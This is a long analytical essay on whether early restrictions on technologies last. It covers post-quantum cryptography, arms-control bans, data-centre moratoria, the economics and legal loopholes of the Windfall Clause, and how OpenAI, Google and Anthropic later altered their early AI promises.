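Replacing a technology can take decades even when almost nobody wants to keep it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that most internet security relies on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. It also proposed to end approval of the old methods by 2035, 19 years after the search began. The White House estimated that the switch would cost federal agencies $7.1 billion over ten years, not counting national security systems.

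The delay in replacing the old algorithms comes from how hard it is to switch. Many organisations have no complete list of where they use the old methods. Engineers cannot easily update the software in a satellite or a payment terminal, and two machines can only use a new method if both support it. Some replacements are also larger. One new type of digital signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Neither lost licence fees nor user resistance explains the delay, because the old algorithms are free to use and most users do not know they exist.

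The change has been much faster where a few companies control the software. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large network provider, used a new method to agree on encryption keys. Browser makers had installed it in ordinary updates, so users didn't have to do anything. Engineers can also design systems so that one algorithm is easy to swap for another. This is a technical version of the early rule that keeps switching easy, and it works even if no one knows which algorithm will fail.

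Until 1996 the United States classified cryptographic techniques as munitions, which held back their development and use by private companies, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Software companies fought this earlier restriction as online commerce grew, because their customers needed secure payments. Dependence on encryption helped defeat the restriction, but today it mainly slows the replacement.

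### Did anyone want the technology?

Most of the early bans that lasted concern things that few people badly wanted. Scharre and Lamberth, who list more than 40 attempts at arms control since ancient times, consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. Governments agreed to keep weapons off the moon before anyone had put them there, but weapons on the moon would have had little military value.

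Early bans on weapons that armies came to want did badly. In 1899 governments banned shells filled with poison gas and bombs dropped from balloons. The balloon ban soon lapsed, and armies used gas throughout much of the First World War. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* reports that when the ban on blinding lasers took effect in 1998, the ICRC called it the first time since 1868 that governments had outlawed a weapon before its use in battle. That leaves out the gas shells, perhaps because the ban on them failed. If failed bans are left out, nearly all early bans will appear to have succeeded.

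Some late restrictions on valuable technologies have lasted. Tens of thousands of soldiers carried guns when Japan invaded Korea in 1592. From 1607 Japan's new rulers moved the gunsmiths to one city, controlled their orders and paid them whether or not they made any guns. Japan made very few firearms for the next 250 years. The government had ended the civil wars, so it had less need of guns, and it had compensated the few producers who would otherwise have lost the most.

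England had less success when it tried to keep its industrial machines from countries that did not yet depend on them but badly wanted them. It banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out of the country from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government repealed the bans as futile. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the episode to argue that technologies with major economic gains are hard to restrict. In these cases, demand for a technology is a better predictor of whether restrictions work than how early they are imposed.

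### Collections of restrained technologies

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because history books focus on weapons that were built and mention the rest only in footnotes. He lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. A preliminary longlist held about 160 cases, though Maas said many needed much more research.

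The list includes far more than cases of deliberate restraint. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas also says that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but electric cars' short range seems at least as good an explanation. Cases like these are evidence that a technology's success is not inevitable, but they are of little help in deciding when a government should restrict one.

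AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower definition. It looks for cases where somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. It finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching written work, then chooses promising ones to study, according to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. By October 2023 it had investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It had not yet investigated others, including CFCs and GM crops, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

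The sums at stake in the three cases ranged from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that it is unclear who could have collected the money. A faster covid vaccine, for example, would have saved many lives but might not have earned its maker much more. In Olson's terms, these technologies had large benefits but few concentrated defenders, so they may be poor guides to a technology that already earns companies billions.

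AI Impacts also found that restraint can reduce later demand. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, and in many places the plants still cannot compete. Someone looking only at today's prices might conclude that nuclear power was never very attractive. The ban on overland supersonic flight may have had a similar effect.

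Both collections start with technologies that somebody held back, so researchers cannot use them to work out how often attempts at restraint fail. That requires a list that also includes the places where nobody acted and the projects that went ahead.

### Data centres with and without early restrictions

The list in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) covers every American county and 2,191 proposed data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run online services and AI. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions, most of them temporary pauses on new projects.

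Counties with a recorded project were more likely to have adopted a restriction (27 percent) than counties without one (about 10 percent). So although 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions had no project on record, that count doesn't show that early restriction is easier. Where the order of events was clear, the project had nearly always come first. Local governments were most likely to act in the six months after an announcement, when residents had something specific to oppose but the developer had usually not started building. The laser ban also passed at about that stage.

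It is less clear that acting early stopped construction. Builders had started on 16 percent of the projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, and on 47 percent of the others. But most projects in the first group were announced in 2026 and had had less than a year to start. After adjusting for month of announcement and project size, Miklian found 8 percentage points fewer starts in the first group, with a margin of error from 17 points fewer to 2 points more. The comparison group also mixes projects that faced a later restriction with those that faced none, so the study does not support Miklian's claim that early restrictions worked better than late ones. Developers cancelled 24 projects in the first group, ten of them before the restriction passed.

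Voters took the restrictive side on all 42 local questions about data centres on 3 November 2026, with median support of 77 percent. But many restrictions don't apply to the projects that prompted them. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centres in March 2026 but let two projects already seeking permits continue under the old rules. Independence also exempted a large data centre that was already under review.

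## The Windfall Clause debate

A company can also restrict itself by promising to give away money it has not yet earned. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, an AI firm would sign a contract to donate part of its profits if they ever reached a large share of the world economy. In a 2019 talk about the project, O'Keefe said that firms should agree to this before any of them came close to such profits. The proposal therefore relies on the idea that firms are more willing to give up profits they do not yet have.

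### What a firm would owe

O’Keefe and colleagues tied the donation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that the thresholds would rise as the economy grew. Their illustrative version works like income tax, with a higher rate on each band of profit:

| Annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band that the firm donates |
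|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent of gross world product, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm in the second band. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the third. A few technology companies have since passed the first threshold, 0.1 percent of gross world product. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $120 billion before tax in 2024, when that threshold was about $111 billion, so it would have owed roughly $90 million. These small early payments are meant to get everyone used to the arrangement and to provide evidence in court that the firm intended to bind itself.

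In the paper's main example, a firm makes a $5 trillion profit from AI in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion a year, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

### The cost of signing early or late

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what this promise would have cost a firm in 2019. They assumed a 1 percent chance that the firm would earn the $5 trillion, in which case it would owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Otherwise it would owe nothing. Because distant payments matter less to a firm, they reduced the value of each one by 10 percent for every year of delay. Together the payments are worth

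$488.12 billion ÷ 0.1 × 0.9⁴¹ = $64.9 billion,

and a 1 percent chance of having to make them costs about $649 million.

The usual way to apply a 10 percent discount rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year instead of multiplying by 0.9. Doing so would raise the estimated cost from $649 million to about $1.08 billion. A large company could afford either amount. The paper compares its estimate with the $447 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor, gave away in 2015, but the estimate covers every payment the firm might ever have to make, not just one year of giving.

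Now suppose the same firm has a 50 percent chance of the windfall and it is only five years away. By the paper's method, the promise costs

0.5 × $488.12 billion ÷ 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = $1.44 trillion,

about 2,200 times as much. The better odds multiply the cost by 50, and the shorter wait multiplies it by 44.

### Reasons for urgency

O'Keefe and colleagues describe the project as time-sensitive because they expect a firm to be less willing to sign once it has a clear prospect of a windfall and therefore more to lose.

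*The Windfall Clause* argues that negotiations would go better early on, while economic conditions are calm, than after some people have become much richer and others resent it. It also appeals to loss aversion, citing studies of advance giving to argue that people more readily commit money they don't yet have, but it acknowledges that what holds for individuals may not hold for firms.

American company law may provide another reason to sign early. Directors have to act in the company's interests, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running such a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 that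 the options would be worth so much. Directors who signed the Clause just before a windfall could not say that they hadn't foreseen the cost.

The law might be unnecessary in the $5 trillion case. Delaware courts, which handle many disputes about large American companies, use the 10 percent limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts as a guide to what is reasonable, and this donation falls just within that limit. They have also approved a gift that one side valued at 15 to 17 percent of the company's income. The law would matter more for a larger windfall, because a firm whose profits reached 10 percent of gross world product would owe about 18 percent of those profits.

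A late signing would impose the $1.44 trillion loss on whoever owned the shares that day. This argument is based on Tullock's transitional gains trap and does not appear in the paper.

### Does a higher cost make firms less willing?

The firm's expected profit rises as fast as the Clause's expected cost. By the same method, the windfall is worth about $6.65 billion to the firm in the first case and $14.8 trillion in the second, and the Clause takes 9.76 percent of it in both cases. A firm that would give up a tenth of a remote windfall has no obvious reason to refuse a tenth of a likely one. Signing early would be easier only if something else also changed between the two cases.

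The windfall matters more to the firm as a whole in the second case. If the firm's ordinary business is worth $100 billion, signing lowers its total value by 0.6 percent in the first case and 9.7 percent in the second. Investors would barely notice the first reduction, but the second might persuade them to back a rival that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues take this risk seriously, because it could help less public-spirited firms win.

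The benefits of signing may also grow more slowly than the cost. The paper lists customer goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. If these are worth $1 billion to the firm however close the windfall is, signing makes sense at a cost of $649 million but not at $1.44 trillion. The value of easier recruitment is probably limited in this way, since a firm can save only so much on salaries.

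Political risk is different, because a government can take more from a firm that earns more. Suppose signing would cut by 20 percentage points the chance that a government takes half the windfall. That is worth 10 percent of the windfall, slightly more than the Clause costs, whether the money is 41 years away or five. A firm with this reason to sign would be no less willing later, and might be more willing if the threat had grown.

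The other possible change is that firms find out who is winning. Suppose ten firms are equally likely to win a windfall. If they all signed, each would gain $20 billion from a calmer political climate, and the eventual winner would donate $100 billion. Before anyone is ahead, each firm expects to pay $10 billion and gain $20 billion, so all ten sign. Once one firm is sure to win, it would lose $80 billion by signing, and the other nine have no windfall to promise. This resembles the restriction that passes unanimously before anyone knows who will lose from it. If this is the main reason to hurry, firms need to sign before one of them takes a clear lead, which could happen long before the profits arrive.

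O'Keefe said in 2019 that firms had generally reacted well to informal pitches, but no leading AI company is yet known to have signed the Clause, despite its low cost. Companies may also gain little goodwill from a promise that costs little because they will probably never have to pay.

### Loopholes

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that the Clause would give a successful firm an overwhelming incentive to find a loophole. He wrote that if the firm made $11 trillion in a year, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for that year alone. That figure would be right for a clause that took nearly everything above $1 trillion. Under the brackets in the 2020 paper, the firm would owe about $1.7 trillion in 2060 and would not spend more than that to avoid paying.

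With this amount, the firm could still outspend the contract's drafters by 170,000 to one, even if they had a generous budget of $10 million. Leike looked for lawsuits with a similar imbalance. In the "McLibel" case of the 1990s, two campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years defending themselves against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million pounds. The campaigners lost, even though the ratio was less than 1,000 to one.

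One reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars buys very little. That seems right about court cases, but a firm could also spend the money lobbying for a law that cancelled the contract.

O'Keefe and colleagues tried to close the obvious loopholes. The Clause would cover subsidiaries, the firm would have to meet its obligation before paying dividends, and the price of any business it sold would count as profit. They also suggested making the firm pay the recipients' legal costs and give them access to any AI that would help the firm in court. But they conceded that other loopholes probably remain.

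Leike's objection applies more strongly to early signing than to late. Lawyers writing the clause decades ahead have to guess how an AI firm will make its money, while lawyers writing it just before the windfall would roughly know. An early clause may therefore be easier to obtain but a worse fit, much like the American computer crime law of 1984.

### When it pays to break the promise

Bridge, then a law student, pointed out that a firm might not need a loophole if it could break the contract cheaply. English courts usually compensate the victim of a broken contract with money, but they ignore losses they consider "remote speculation". If a firm sold its most promising AI system a year before the windfall to a company that never signed, the recipients would have to convince a judge that the system was about to earn more than 1 percent of the world's output. The judge could order the firm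 to keep its promise instead of paying damages, but probably wouldn't if the buyer had acted in good faith.

To see why a firm might take the risk, suppose it owes $488 billion. If it refuses to pay, the recipients have a 60 percent chance of winning the whole sum in court, and the firm's lawyers cost $20 billion. Refusing costs 0.6 × $488 billion + $20 billion = $313 billion on average, which is $175 billion less than paying. Reputation aside, the firm would pay only if the recipients had at least a 96 percent chance of winning. Bridge accepts that a court is unlikely to be sceptical about profits a firm has already made, so the danger is greatest shortly before the windfall.

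O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a firm would not sell such a system for less than its full value, because its shareholders would lose. Bridge replied that a well-informed majority shareholder could avoid this loss. The firm could exchange the business for shares in the buyer before others realised its value, then distribute those shares to its shareholders. The shareholders would keep the windfall, and the Clause would no longer apply to it.

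In a companion piece, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge examined nine legal questions and marked only the lack of good remedies as a definite problem with no easy fix. It would help if the contract let a panel of experts set the damages. It would also help if the firm promised shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something that money cannot replace.

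Bridge also warned that if many firms signed and encouraged others to join, the British competition authority might treat this as an illegal arrangement between competitors, which would void the contracts. Bridge thought this unlikely but advised firms not to publicise their signing loudly. Following this advice would lose firms much of the goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile.

### Who would spend the money

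A writer known as Larks raised a different problem in 2023, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. Ordinary profits belong to shareholders, including millions of people with pensions. Larks feared that donations under the Clause would in practice go wherever the chief executive wanted. A chief executive who owns 10 percent of a firm would normally have 10 percent of its profits to spend on anything. If the Clause made the firm donate half its profits, that person would have 5 percent to spend on anything and perhaps another 50 percent to spend on favourite causes. Someone with strong political views may prefer this, and would then have more reason to race for the windfall and to stop a rival from getting it.

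A commenter replied that the designs in the 2020 paper send the money to a trust outside the firm's control. Larks answered that no firm seemed to have set up such a binding trust, and that managers would have great influence over its design. Another suggestion was to let shareholders choose where their portion goes. Larks thought this would weaken the chief executive's reason to race, but noted that shareholders who already give to charity could redirect their usual donations.

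Larks proposed that all the firms name the same recipients in advance. This seems the best answer, and it is another reason to settle the terms early, because a firm that expects to win soon will want to choose the recipients itself. Larks also noticed that the brackets apply to profits before tax, so if a government taxed very large profits heavily, the tax and the donation together could exceed the firm's profits. Basing the donation on profits after tax would solve this.

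### A model of competing firms

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack used a mathematical model to study whether firms would want to sign the clause. They started from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several firms race to build a very powerful AI. Each firm has a capability set by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster.

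A disaster gives every firm a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. If e is 0.5, losing is half as bad as a disaster. When firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.2.

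Now suppose both firms have promised to donate 71 percent of the prize if they win, and both consider a donation to be 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The rival gains less by winning, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety, and the leader can be completely safe and still win. Both firms are better off, with the leader's payoff rising to 0.71 and the rival's to 0.57.

Bova and colleagues found that firms gain from signing under a wide range of conditions, and usually gain more when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. They also compared an early clause, which firms sign before they know their capabilities, with a late one, signed afterwards. The late clause was often easier to agree on, because firms could promise just enough to make the race safe. This conflicts with the argument for urgency, but Bova and colleagues still advise against waiting,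 since persuading every competitor takes time.

They also concluded that firms would rarely wish to withdraw from an early clause. Their formulas make this doubtful when there are few competitors. Their comparison averages over all possible leads, but a leader deciding whether to withdraw knows its actual lead. In their main two-firm example, capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 2, and e is 0.5. If both firms promise the whole prize early on and consider a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster, each expects 0.6 with the clause and 0.58 without it, so both sign. But a leader more than 0.3 ahead would get more than 0.6 without the clause, and this happens 72 percent of the time. With ten firms, leads are usually smaller, and this happens about 20 percent of the time.

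The model therefore supports signing before firms know who will win, at least in a two-firm race, but it also suggests that the winner will often regret signing. That makes enforcement crucial, but the model leaves it out and assumes that the winner pays. It also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that a windfall always comes with some risk of disaster, and that winners and losers feel the same way about the donations. If Larks is right, the winner will enjoy directing the money, while its rivals will dislike this as much as they dislike losing. The clause would then do nothing to make the race safer.

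### Proposals since 2025

More recent proposals would mostly collect money before any firm earns a windfall. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue. Attention turned to public ownership in 2026. That June, President Trump told reporters that giving the public a partnership in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

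That month Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half ownership of the largest American AI companies. The bill's fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay an initial annual dividend of 5 percent, or $1,000 for each person in the country, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the plan also includes money for housing and other public needs. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British member of parliament Liam Byrne called for a national fund to help build AI infrastructure and share the proceeds.

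O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a public fund in 2020. They saw advantages in it, such as getting companies used to sharing from the start, but they expected a government takeover of shares to meet intense political opposition. By July 2026 most Americans favoured making AI firms hand over half their stock, according to a poll described by Tilo (2026) in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. The companies' growth seems to have made a large claim on their wealth more popular. Public support does not ensure that such a law can be passed or carried out, however, and Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism for public stakes existed.

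The companies may also have become more willing to share. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, dozens of times the estimated cost of signing the Windfall Clause in 2019. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation. For OpenAI, giving up 5 percent would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing 50 percent by more than 10 percentage points. This benefit would grow with the company. However, a reported discussion is much weaker evidence of willingness to share than a signed contract.

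Critics doubt that such funds suit AI companies. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that these companies are very different from the industries behind funds like Norway's, which invests the country's oil revenue. A government that owns shares in a company also loses money when it restricts that company, and under the Sanders plan, voters would too. If a safety rule cut the fund's dividend by a quarter, each person would lose $250 a year. The bill might compensate for this conflict of interest by creating an independent commission with the power to block harmful decisions by the companies. But a payment to every citizen would give the whole country, including people who never use AI, a reason to protect AI profits.

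## What AI companies did with their early promises

In 2019, a year before the paper that proposed the Windfall Clause, OpenAI made a promise much like it. The company limited how much its investors could ever earn and said that everything above the limit would go to its parent charity. At the time it had about 100 employees and no products. In October 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, OpenAI removed the limit and gave investors ordinary shares.

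### A cap of 100 times

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab funded by donations. By 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to give that much, so OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control.

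OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. It expected to set lower caps for later investors as it made progress. Any profit beyond these caps belonged to the nonprofit, and only directors with no financial stake in the company could vote on payouts.

OpenAI committed more firmly to its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, than to its profit cap. It wrote that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" but might update the structure "as the world changes".

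Later investors negotiated their own caps, according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI did not acknowledge this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would be about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty. An investor who had already reached the cap could keep earning 20 percent a year, roughly double the long-run return on American shares. If the reports were right, OpenAI had weakened the promise well before openly abandoning it.

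### The investors' conditions

By the end of 2024, OpenAI needed far more than $10 billion. OpenAI (2024) said investors were willing to provide it but "need conventional equity" for sums this large.

Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not change its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). OpenAI had also promised them it would remove the cap on their returns, according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*.

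In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a further investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025) described it as the largest private funding round on record. Under the terms in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment would be up to $30 billion if, by about the end of the year, OpenAI changed how it divided its profits, and $10 billion if it did not. Together, this deal and the earlier one made $26.6 billion depend on the restructuring.

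Altman gave another reason for removing the cap in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is hard to reconcile with the investors' conditions. If competition keeps every company's profits modest, nobody will reach the cap and there is little reason to remove it. Altman's argument is stronger if the later caps really were single-digit multiples. Someone who invested at a valuation of $300 billion with a cap of five times would reach it at about $1.5 trillion, and a company could be worth that much without dominating AGI.

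OpenAI probably dropped its cap on investors' returns more because it needed new investment than because it depended on existing revenue. Its customers had no stake in the cap, and it could have kept selling subscriptions without removing it. But it also had to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors who could instead put their money into rivals with no cap. A company that could pay for its own growth might have kept the promise.

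### What the foundation received

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its company into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) announced that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI that December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

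The foundation reportedly held only about 2 percent of OpenAI before the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers and campaigners. But the foundation had also owned all the profits above the caps, which it gave up. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how well the company does.

Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. If the company turned out to be worth $500 billion, the old arrangement would have given the foundation $10 billion and the new one gives it $130 billion. At $5 trillion, the old arrangement would have given it $4.02 trillion (2 percent of the first trillion and all of the other four), and the new one gives it $1.3 trillion. The foundation gets the same amount under both if the company is worth about $1.32 trillion. OpenAI has not published the caps, so the real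 break-even point could be much higher or lower.

The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. From a starting valuation of $500 billion, that would mean a valuation of roughly $5 trillion. The warrant therefore restores some of the foundation's claim on extreme success. OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" but has not said how many there would be. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could also bias the foundation towards speed when it is supposed to be a check on the company.

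Leaving aside the warrant, the foundation has exchanged a claim on a windfall for a much bigger share of ordinary success. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the opposite. A firm that signed their Windfall Clause would owe almost nothing until its profits were enormous.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would also have ended the nonprofit's control. The new company would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have funded charitable work in fields such as health and education.

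The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had the power to intervene. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in this case are all of humanity, as Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In exchange for not opposing the revised plan, they secured several commitments:

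- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, and can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review it.

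These commitments are harder to drop than the cap was. The California Department of Justice's (2025) agreement with OpenAI ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI had written its older duty to put the mission first into its own operating agreement, as Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier letter.

There are still ways around the new terms. The foundation's power rests on a special class of shares, which its board can give up. When the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year, by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain considered the outcome substantially better than the first plan but worse than the old structure, which put the mission before profit in every decision.

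California also had an interest in keeping OpenAI happy. Its agreement with the company mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state alongside its safety concessions. Outsiders can't tell whether this interest softened the terms, but the state did not depend on OpenAI in this way in 2019.

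The attorneys general and the investors mostly wanted different things. SoftBank's published condition concerned how OpenAI divided its profits and did not mention who controlled the company. OpenAI could therefore leave the nonprofit in control, remove the cap on investors' profits and still collect SoftBank's money.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in August 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to reject his claims because he had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge accepted the verdict, which did not address whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

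Musk and OpenAI disagreed about when any breach had occurred. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk argued the breach was not complete until 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk's account of the caps can't be entirely right, because Altman still described the structure as capped in May 2025. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

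Deadlines like this make it harder to enforce an early promise. A company may set up a subsidiary one year, loosen a limit a few years later and then abolish the limit altogether. Someone who sues at the first step may struggle to prove harm, but waiting until the last step may mean missing the deadline. The attorneys general avoided the problem by reviewing the restructuring before it happened.

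### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google was already one of the world's largest companies, but it earned very little from military AI, so it made the promise before it depended on that income.

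Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. By then military work was a much bigger opportunity, and Google had been sharing a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. Google had published the promise as company policy, and nobody outside the company had a clear right to enforce it. Employees had won the promise by threatening to make an earlier contract more trouble than it was worth, which was easier because that contract was small.

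### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it had just begun to earn revenue. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic kept part of its Responsible Scaling Policy under commercial pressure. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the required security standard to exclude some insider threats.

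In February 2026, with revenue running at about $14 billion a year, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development unilaterally. It now promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, and to publish regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which is a version of Collingridge's information problem.

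Kaplan's argument might be correct, but Anthropic could have foreseen the competition. OpenAI and Google were already ahead of it in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind. Anthropic may have made its promise partly hoping that other companies or governments would adopt something similar. Several companies published safety policies, but none of these committed the whole industry to pause.

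### Google's 1 percent

Google's founders told prospective shareholders in a 2004 letter that they expected to give the company's foundation about 1 percent of Google's equity and profits "in some form". O'Keefe and colleagues report that Google kept this promise.

Google's annual profit was about $106 million in the year before the 2004 letter and about $100 billion in 2024. One percent of the 2024 profit is $1 billion, a large sum for a foundation but the same share of profits that shareholders would have given up in 2004. The letter's wording also let Google count different kinds of giving. The case is good evidence that a company can keep a small promise as it grows nearly a thousandfold, but it is little evidence about whether companies would keep promises to give away half of a windfall.

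### Why some promises lasted

| Promise | Outsider with power to enforce it | Cost when it came due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019) | State attorneys general | Very high | OpenAI exchanged it for a larger stake for the foundation |
| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI (2019) | State attorneys general | Possibly high | Survived in a narrower form |
| Google's ban on weapons work (2018) | None | Lost contracts | Google dropped it |
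| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | None | Possibly a lost lead | Anthropic made it conditional |
| Google's 1 percent (2004) | Probably none | About 1 percent | Google kept it |

Five promises by three companies can show what can happen to a promise, but not how often it happens. These cases are also famous mostly because a company broke or changed its promise, while a firm that keeps a small one gets little attention.

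The profit cap was legally binding because it was part of OpenAI's contracts with its investors, but it was still removed because everyone who could enforce it was willing to change it. The investors wanted it gone, and the nonprofit that would have received the excess profits agreed to give them up. The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously, although most of its members would also be directors of the company.

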